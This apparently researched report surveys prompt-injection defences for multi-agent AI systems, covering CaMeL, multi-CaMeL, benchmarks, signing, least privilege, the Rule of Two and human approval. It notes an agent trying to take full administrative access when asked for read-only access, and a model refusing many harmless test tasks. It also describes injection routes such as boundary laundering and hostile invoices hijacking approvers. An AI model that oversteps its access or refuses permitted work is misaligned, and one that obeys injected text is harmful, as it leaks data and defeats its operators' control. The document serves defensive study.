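The researchers built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent that could send emails and Slack messages. All three ran CaMeL, with GPT-5.2 as both the privileged model, which plans, and the quarantined model, which reads. The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all the job applicants. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

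The orchestrator's privileged model wrote a three-line program before any agent opened the database. The first line requested the applicants' records from the database agent, and the second had the quarantined model summarise them. The third sent the notification agent a request to send the summary to Julie, with the summary's text pasted in.

The database agent and the orchestrator followed the same plans they would have followed with a clean database. But the injected instruction remained in the summary, so the notification agent received it as part of its user's request. Its privileged model read that request, as it is supposed to, and wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker.

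This is boundary laundering, and no agent broke its own guarantee. The test ran without CaMeL's optional security policies, but a policy based on provenance might not have helped, because the attacker's address was now in the notification agent's instructions and the agent's interpreter would have treated it as trusted. A fixed list of permitted recipients would still have blocked the email.

Protecting each agent stops attacks that need to change the plan of the agent that reads the hostile text. OMNI-LEAK, which needed a database agent to query a private table, failed in all five attempts against agents running CaMeL. Five attempts are weak evidence by themselves, but CaMeL's design explains the result, because the database agent's plan contained no query to the private table and text in the public table could not add one.

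### Why the problem is general

A better-written orchestrator might have avoided this particular leak. But *Can CaMeLs Talk?* also offers a proof that the problem is general, based on two assumptions about what agents can do:

- For any agent and any of its tools, some instruction makes the agent call that tool and return the result.
- For any agent and any two of its tools, some instruction makes the agent call the first and then call the second with input that depends on the first result. Other agents count as tools here, and both calls can go to the same one.

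According to the theorem, any such system with at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity, even if each agent has it individually.

The proof starts with the agent that has the untrusted tool. Since it isn't alone, it must have a child or a parent. If it has a child, some instruction makes it call the tool and then give the child an instruction built from the result, so the child's plan depends on untrusted data.

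If the agent has a parent, the parent can be given an instruction that makes it ask the agent for the tool's result, then call the same agent again with an instruction that depends on the answer. For example, the manufacturer's orchestrator might ask the reader agent for the text of an invoice, then ask it to find the other documents that the text mentions. The reader agent safely treats the invoice as data during the first call, but receives part of it as an instruction in the second.

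The assumptions are mild, because much of an orchestrator's job is using one worker's answer to instruct another. The conclusion is only that at least one request creates the weakness, and it gives no success rate. A plan also counts as compromised once untrusted data has entered the instruction behind it, even though a robust model might read the injection and still write the same plan. In the example, the injection did change GPT-5.2's plan.

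In *SoK*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. They note that a run can become unsafe even when each exchange between agents is valid, because a summary or delegation omits the origin of data that a later decision depends on.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, splits every call from one agent to another into a message and a set of variables. The message is a plain-language instruction that the child agent's privileged model reads. The variables are named values that the child agent's program can use but its privileged model never sees.

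In the job applicant example, the orchestrator would send the notification agent a message asking it to send the supplied content to Julie on Slack, and would pass the summary as a variable. The notification agent would write its program from the message alone, and the program would fetch the summary only when it ran.

Even if the orchestrator is told to use this format, its privileged model could still write a program that pastes the summary into the message. The interpreter therefore blocks any message that depends on a tool's output, and it keeps each variable's provenance attached when the variable passes to another agent.

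The first rule is enough to restore control-flow integrity. The user's request determines the orchestrator's plan, including every message the orchestrator could send. Each message determines a worker's plan, and so on down the tree. The second rule lets a company enforce its policies across the whole system, because the notification agent's interpreter can still trace an address to the database.

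Multi-CaMeL doesn't remove the hostile text, so the summary Julie receives may still contain the attacker's sentence, and an assistant that reads her Slack messages could follow it. The attacker could also still use branch steering, for instance to influence which of two prepared messages a worker receives.

### MultiAgentDojo

To measure the effect, the researchers adapted AgentDojo into MultiAgentDojo, a test for systems of agents. They divided the tools in each simulated workplace among two to four workers and added an orchestrator. In the bank, for example, one worker handles transactions, another reads files and a third manages account details. Without attacks, models completed about as many tasks as in the original test.

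Each of five models then faced 949 attacked tasks in each of three configurations. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

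GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro account for about 94% of the successful attacks on unprotected systems, so the 12.9% average describes none of the five models well. Flash Lite's low rate may reflect limited ability more than resistance to injection, since it completed only 28% of ordinary tasks and carrying out an attack also takes some skill.

With CaMeL on each agent, about nine of 4,745 attacks succeeded, and all of them involved boundary laundering, as the theory predicts. Multi-CaMeL stopped every attack, so its measured advantage over protecting each agent separately is based on about nine cases.

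In one of these cases, the user wanted to send Dora and Eve feedback on their websites. The orchestrator pasted the text of a hostile page into its instructions to the Slack worker, which then sent a link to somebody else. With multi-CaMeL, the system resisted a different injection in the same task. The researchers describe the task as completed, but the orchestrator had written compliments about both sites into its program before any agent opened them.

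The researchers warn that adaptive attacks might succeed where the fixed attacks behind GPT-5.5's 0.0% failed. The same warning applies to the 0.2%. AgentDojo's attacks were written for a single assistant, and an attacker who knew how an orchestrator passed on its results could write text that would survive that step. The multi-CaMeL result is better supported because the design blocks this route however the attack is worded, as long as the interpreter works correctly.

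### The cost of carrying provenance

CaMeL already reduces the share of tasks that agents complete, and Multi-CaMeL reduces it further. On the industrial asset tasks, the extra loss averaged only 3.2 percentage points. It was larger for most models on MultiAgentDojo, where the models completed the following shares of tasks without an attack.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
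|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (45 tasks without refusals) | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the test with prompt injection, so its row covers only the 45 tasks without refusals. The researchers call the extra loss of completed tasks under multi-CaMeL modest. That is fair for Fable 5, but GPT-4.1 completed less than a third as many tasks as it did without protection. The two strongest models lost the smallest share of their completed tasks.

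Tracking provenance can also block harmless work through label creep. Anything derived from labelled data inherits the label, and labels accumulate until the security rules stop safe actions. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this without language models. Once a simulated agent had handled sensitive data, it stayed marked as sensitive for the rest of the task.

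In a simulation with five working agents, where four of a task's 20 tool calls were sensitive, sending work through a central orchestrator raised the share of calls affected by a sensitive label by about five percentage points compared with letting agents contact each other directly. Direct links reduced this label creep but gave the company more connections to monitor. Assigning the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. No arrangement eliminated label creep, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that companies also need a safe way to remove labels. The simulation did not test Multi-CaMeL, which should suffer less from label creep because it labels individual values, not whole agents.

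The guarantee also depends on accurate tracking. Multi-CaMeL's interpreter, like CaMeL's, misses some indirect connections between data. In a single CaMeL agent, a missed connection can defeat a policy but can't add a step to the plan. Multi-CaMeL, however, relies on the interpreter's tracking to keep a tool's output out of the next agent's instructions. But the known gap lets untrusted data influence which of the program's existing values is chosen, so an attacker would probably struggle to pass a whole new instruction through it.

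*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) offers a stricter alternative, a small programming language for agents with computer-checked security proofs. The language guarantees noninterference, which means that changing untrusted data cannot change the probabilities of outcomes it is not supposed to affect, though it may change whether the program finishes. This also rules out branch steering, unless the program explicitly declares a piece of data trusted.

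An agent written in this language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks in AgentDojo's simulated bank. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with policy checks turned off.

### Four defences in a six-agent system

Paul and Nandy tried to protect a whole system by combining four defences, most of which a company could add without redesigning its agents. Their test system used an orchestrator and five specialist agents to analyse financial documents. They tested 14 kinds of attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, using 50 texts for each kind. They reported the highest success rate among the three models for each kind.

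The first defence adds a cryptographic signature and a provenance record to every message between agents. The second filters each agent's inputs and outputs, and the third limits each role to a fixed set of tools. The fourth monitors communication for anything unusual, such as a message to an unexpected recipient. The baseline in the next table had only warnings in the agents' prompts.

| Where the attack enters | Baseline | Signing and provenance only | All four defences |
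|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | 19% | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool output | 43% | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Orchestrator's coordination | 28% | 18% | 3.4% |

Overall, the success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. Weighting the last column by the number of attacks of each kind gives a total of about 3.2%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Either figure would be a large improvement, and the defences increased the running time by only 4.7%.

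However, the models are old, and current ones would probably resist more of the attacks even without the defences. Paul and Nandy also didn't adapt the attacks to the four defences, though they had revised the attack texts to get past the prompt warnings, and they acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better. One of the filters is a classifier that looks for instructions in data, the kind of detector that Nasr and colleagues repeatedly defeated. The study also doesn't report how many legitimate tasks the defended system completed, so a company can't compare it with multi-CaMeL on that measure.

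### What a signature proves

Signing and provenance together cut the success rate of attacks through messages from 31% to 2.8%. Paul and Nandy explain that "injected instructions cannot forge valid signatures". This is true when an outsider without the key inserts or alters a message, but one of the attacks they describe starts with a compromised agent that puts instructions into its own output. That agent's software would sign the output like any other message. The signature would correctly show who sent the message and that nobody had altered it since, even though the sender had been hijacked.

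The paper doesn't explain why such messages would fail the check. The test messages may have lacked valid signatures, or the provenance records may have let agents reject text from outside. Paul and Nandy tested signing and provenance only together, so their result doesn't show what signing achieves alone.

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested signing more directly. An orchestrator turned a user's request into a list of requirements, and trusted software signed the list. Other agents then proposed a decision, and software checked it against the list. When the researchers altered an unsigned list on its way to the other agents, the final decision broke a requirement in 50% to 92% of runs, depending on the model. With signed lists this never happened, because the system detected the change and stopped without completing the task.

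The researchers then added one hostile line to the request before the orchestrator read it. The table shows how often the system with signed lists made a decision that broke one of the user's requirements.

| Model | No attack | Hostile line added before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |

Every bad decision under this attack involved a list that was already wrong when the software signed it. The models tested were small, but the rate also rose, from 8.3% to 75.0%, in an exploratory test of 12 tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna.

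Chen and colleagues also designed checks to run before signing, such as refusing to sign if the list seemed to omit a requirement. On the recorded runs, these checks blocked all the bad decisions caused by the hostile line, but also blocked between 11% and 46% of ordinary requests. The researchers based some checks on the wording of their own attacks, so new attacks would probably get past them more often.

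Signing messages between agents is still worthwhile where someone could alter them. A2A, a protocol that Google introduced for communication between agents, lets an agent's owner sign the card that describes the agent. According to Chen and colleagues, the protocol defines no equivalent protection for the messages themselves.

The receiver of a report from a possibly hijacked agent needs to check it against evidence that the agent could not have written. As Ghosh (2026) writes in *PCM*, "A lying agent that signs with its own key signs its own lie." In Ghosh's system, a separate service logs tool calls and human approvals, and agents can't write to the log. If an agent reports that a manager approved a refund, it has to attach the log entry.

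Ghosh tested this on 712 false messages. A receiver using plain A2A accepted all of them, and one using the log accepted ten. All ten cited something that had been true but no longer was, such as a software test that passed before someone changed the code. The log can prove that an agent opened an invoice or that a clerk approved a payment, but not that the invoice's total is correct. A hijacked agent can also still request anything it has permission to request.

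A company could also require approval from more than one agent. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied software that carries out an action only with valid signatures from enough approved parties. When the signatures were invalid, two of the models still requested the action in more than half of the trials, but the software blocked every request. The software could not detect a false claim if enough compromised parties had validly signed it.

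If the rule requires two of three signatures, an attacker has to compromise two parties. This makes the attack harder only if the parties fail independently, and agents that read the same document may not. One hostile invoice could hijack two approving agents, and the software would receive two valid signatures.

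## What limits the damage when an agent is hijacked?

Two agents that read the same hostile invoice may both approve payment. David C advises companies to treat prompt injection as a residual risk, one that remains after they have done what they can to prevent it, and to distrust any product whose maker claims to "stop" it. A company that accepts this has to decide in advance how much a hijacked agent could do. The controls that set this limit work even if no model detects the injection.

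### Narrow permissions

The principle of least privilege is to give each agent only the access its task requires. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a hypothetical company that ignores this principle. The company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at launch. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

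The agencies recommend checking permissions again at every request and using credentials that expire when a task ends. The manufacturer could let its invoice agent read purchase orders and queue payments to accounts on file, but not edit supplier records. A clerk would have to update the record by hand when a supplier changed banks, but an injected request to change an account would fail even if the agent tried to carry it out.

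An agent should also be unable to widen its own access. At Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check blocked the attempt. No attacker was involved, but a hijacked agent could try the same thing on purpose.

Many agents inherit the credentials of a person or a system, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. If every employee's requests run through one powerful shared account, a hijacked agent can reach everything that account can. An agent that acts with the current user's rights can reach only what that user can, which may still be a lot. EchoLeak needed only one employee's access, and ServiceNow's agents could open a confidential ticket because an administrator was using them.

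David C recommends a stricter rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model processing someone's text should have its privileges reduced to that person's. ServiceNow's agents could not then have opened the confidential ticket after reading the attacker's ticket, because the attacker's account did not have access to the confidential one. The rule is harder to apply to an assistant that reads a whole inbox, since one message from a stranger would leave the assistant with almost no privileges.

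A login system alone can't enforce such a rule. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a valid credential may let an agent into a system without showing which actions anyone has authorised. Security teams also have to verify who the agent is acting for.

### Isolation

An agent that can contact only a short list of approved addresses has few ways to send stolen data out. Someone has to maintain the list, as Salesforce found when a domain on its list lapsed. The list also doesn't stop data from leaving through the agent's normal work, as when the coding agents on GitHub leaked their keys in comments they were allowed to post.

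A sandbox separates the agent from the rest of the computer and usually from the network. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. This may be one reason so few of the public OpenClaw configurations had effective isolation turned on.

Sandboxes work best for agents that can do their whole job inside one, such as agents that write and test code. A sandbox would prevent a hijacked invoice agent from installing software or attacking other machines, but it would not stop the agent from paying the wrong amount, because its payment tool has to reach the company's real payment system.

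### Undoing and reconstructing an attack

A company can recover from a hijack more easily if it can undo what the agent did. Software can keep old versions of a record, move deleted files to a holding area and delay payments for a day. The delay gives the company time to notice a problem, though honest suppliers also wait longer. An email can't be recalled reliably, so an agent that writes to outsiders might save drafts for a person to send.

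To undo an attack, the company also has to know what happened. David C suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Failed tool calls deserve attention because an attacker will probably need several tries, and the failures may show up before an attack works.

Logs have to be stored where the agent can't change them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it. In one of their scenarios, a malicious employee asks a software update agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent deletes them because its permissions allow it to.

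Full logs are most useful once the company knows something is wrong. If a supplier complains about a missing payment, the log can show which invoice the agent had read before it changed the account, and which other records it changed afterwards.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns several of these limits into a single design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

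- **A:** it processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C also covers agents that change records without sending data anywhere. If a job needs all three properties, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously and needs supervision, either from a person who approves its actions or through "another reliable means of validation".

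The invoice agent has all three. It needs both the invoices and the purchase orders, so the company would have to restrict C by requiring approval for payments and changes to records. Two of Meta's examples have close equivalents in most large companies: a research assistant that browses the web, which could look for new suppliers, and a coding agent that works on internal systems. The table shows what each role gives up.

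| Role | Restricted property | How the company restricts it | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | C | A person approves payments and changes to records | Payment runs that need no staff |
| Supplier research agent | B | The browser runs in a sandbox with no saved logins, and the agent gets little private information | Comparisons with the company's own contracts and prices |
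| Internal coding agent | A | A filter admits only text by trusted authors, and people review what it wrongly blocks | Quick use of public bug reports and outside documentation |

An agent can move between these arrangements during a session. For example, the research agent could browse first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens the company's contracts. It could still compare prices, but any hostile text it had picked up could not cause it to send the contract data out.

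An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a diagram that accompanied the rule labelled every combination of two properties "Safe". But an agent with A and C can follow a stranger's instructions to post spam or delete shared work, even if it has no access to private data. An agent with A and B can mislead the employee who reads its answer. The safety of an agent with B and C depends on the filter that keeps untrusted text out, and a trusted colleague may unknowingly paste in a hostile web page.

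Meta qualifies the diagram in its text, where it says that the rule prevents the most severe consequences of injection but not lesser ones such as misinformation, and that it supplements least privilege without replacing it. Evoke Security (2025) objects that requiring human approval only shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails".

A company can also be misled if it applies the rule to each agent separately. If the manufacturer splits the work between an invoice reader with property A and a payments agent with B and C, each agent complies. But if the invoice reader can send the payments agent free text, the two together have all three properties. The company should apply the rule to the whole path from the stranger's text to the payment, and limit what the invoice reader can pass on.

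Meta hopes that oversight agents will eventually provide the required supervision, because human approval is disruptive or ineffective for agents that run in the background. An oversight agent would have to be reliable under attack, and there is reason to doubt that it would be, because errors are correlated between models.

### Human approval

A person can stop a harmful action even if an injection has fooled every model involved. But people's attention is limited, so a company has to choose which actions need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that the system's designers or operators should make this choice, never the agent. They recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Their examples of actions that need approval include resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. For the invoice agent, the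 company might require approval for a new bank account, a first payment to a new supplier and any payment above the purchase order amount.

Approval prompts become less effective when they appear too often. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 97% of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* discusses an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or told the software to stop asking about shell commands.

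Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in an artificial environment, without telling them what it was measuring. At some point in each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

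Auto mode, Anthropic's automated checker, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers had refused six of the 116 it allowed. Using both would therefore have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), so human review would have added very little. People might do better if the checker left them only a few prompts to consider, but the experiment didn't test this.

The testers had no project of their own to protect, and an accountant may check a payment more carefully than a paid tester checks a command. Anthropic also ran the study to support making auto mode the default. Even so, the testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, so a company shouldn't count routine approval as a strong defence, especially since an attacker would try to make the request look ordinary.

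Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but less convincingly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

Suppose the invoice agent makes five tool calls for each of 400 invoices a month. A clerk who has to approve every call will get 2,000 prompts a month, or about 100 per working day. If only new bank accounts, new suppliers and excessive payments need approval, the clerk may get ten prompts a month and have time to investigate each one.

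Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may pay more attention to larger decisions, though they can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety. Approving a plan does not protect against an injection that arrives later, unless software restricts the agent to the plan, as CaMeL does.

Some companies review an agent's work more closely when the stakes are higher. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but returns to manual review when the agent's work affects other teams. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

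The reviewer needs to see the action itself, because a hijacked agent's explanation may repeat the attacker's story. OWASP's list of risks for agents, as summarised by Auth0, includes "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", in which attackers use an agent's persuasiveness to manipulate people into unsafe actions. For a change to a supplier's bank account, the screen should show the old and new account numbers and the document the new number came from. It should also show the supplier's phone number from the company's own records, so that the clerk doesn't call a number the attacker put on the invoice.

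Banning some actions is better than asking the user to approve them. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This prevents a tired user from allowing it with one click, but the ban still relies on the checker to recognise the action.

### A thousand agents in sandboxes

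Anthropic combined several of these controls in an experiment with 1,000 agents, one of which led the team and assigned work to the other 999. The agents reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*).

Each agent had its own sandbox with no internet access, connected only to a gateway that passed requests to the model, a shared code repository and a shared database. A classifier vetted each command and file edit in advance, and an offline monitor reviewed everything the team did. The sandbox limits what an agent can reach even if the classifier misjudges a command, while the monitor can find patterns that are hard to see in a single action. An offline monitor can't block an action, so it is most useful when the other layers have kept the damage small.

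This mathematics task did not test prompt injection, because no outsider could put text in front of the agents. They worked from a standard mathematics library and material the researchers supplied, which consisted of the 60 statements to prove, the definitions and 47 results that were already proved. If one agent had read a hostile instruction, it could have spread through the shared database where agents left notes for each other.

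The task was also easier to secure than most company work because the agents didn't need the internet to do it, and a program could check every proof, regardless of which agent wrote it or why. By contrast, an invoice agent has to read what outsiders send, and no program can determine from an invoice alone whether its total is fraudulent.

### Models as insider risks

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants companies to apply this kind of containment to every advanced model. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) argues that engineers can trace the behaviour of traditional software to particular code but can't do the same for a model. He therefore thinks companies should treat a model like an employee with access to important systems, who can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control without being malicious.

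Nadella recommends using models to test and verify each other, but warns that this can produce "nested black boxes", with one opaque model monitoring another. The controls on what a model can access and do must therefore be outside the model. This follows the 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to tamper with the mechanism that enforces its permissions. Nadella also calls for tamper-proof records of every meaningful action and for an emergency brake that always lets an authorised person stop a model mid-task.

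A hijacked agent is like an employee working for an outsider, but the comparison is imperfect. A sentence in an invoice would rarely persuade an accountant to change another supplier's bank details, and an employee who did it knowingly could lose their job or go to prison. An attacker who finds wording that works on one agent can use it on every copy. Agents therefore need tighter limits than employees in the same role. An emergency stop helps only if someone notices the problem in time, and a hijacked agent may need only seconds to queue a payment.

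### Official guidance

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces OWASP's December 2025 list of the ten main risks for agentic applications. OWASP says more than 100 experts contributed to the list. The risks include hijacked goals, misused tools, insecure communication between agents, and failures that spread from one agent to others. The list also extends least privilege to "least agency", which TechRepublic explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. For example, an agent might have permission to make payments but not to decide on its own when to make one.

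The UK and Australian cyber agencies, like OWASP, favour limiting what an agent can do over relying on the model's behaviour. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the UK's NCSC called for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls in August 2026. A month earlier, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had separately recommended minimum permissions, human approval for high-impact actions and continuous monitoring.

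The joint guidance from the six agencies is stricter than much current practice. It recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the manufacturer's invoice agent as first described. It also recommends redundant agents that validate each other's output, and approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, but the evidence doesn't justify that much confidence in agents checking each other. Their agreement may mean little if they run on similar models or read the same document. For high-stakes actions, the guidance adds a person's approval.

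NIST's work is at an earlier stage. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft from November, sets out common terms for attacks and defences and is meant to inform later standards. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second post in a NIST series on how to identify agents and authorise what they do. The agency's AI Agent Standards Initiative also covers security and identity research, according to ExecutiveGov.

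*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, largely omits prompt injection. It gives ten practices for incidents in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed. Its definition of these incidents excludes actions that an "adversarial source" directed, so it doesn't cover hijacked agents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, but a company that used the definition for its own incident reports would leave out successful injections.

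All of this guidance is voluntary, though a regulator or a contract could later make it binding. The six agencies state that they accept no responsibility for losses from relying on their advice. The law firm Pillsbury expects that NIST's initiative could influence procurement requirements, checks on vendors and possibly the supervision of regulated industries. Companies remain subject to existing laws, such as data protection laws, when an agent causes a breach.

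### Who bears the loss

When a vendor accepts that a flaw is a bug, it usually pays to fix it, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. ServiceNow called its agents' behaviour intended and left customers to change the risky settings themselves. A customer that didn't change them would bear any loss first. It might try to recover the money from ServiceNow, but the documented warning would probably make that harder.

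Nadella similarly writes that companies using a model remain responsible whatever assurances its provider gives. This is sound security advice, but it also suits Microsoft, which sells AI to businesses. The Business Index's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Tells Businesses to Treat AI as an Insider Threat* (2026) observes that buyers now bear the cost and liability and will probably have to build the emergency brake themselves.

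Responsibility can be just as unclear inside the company. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, notes that agentic systems can obscure what caused an action, making it hard to decide who is liable for a poor decision. For example, an invoice could hijack a reader agent, and an orchestrator could pass the agent's request to a clerk, who approves it as the eightieth prompt of the day. The log would then show the clerk's name. The six agencies recommend assigning ownership of the risk before deployment. The owner should have the authority to narrow the agent's permissions, which the clerk doesn't have.
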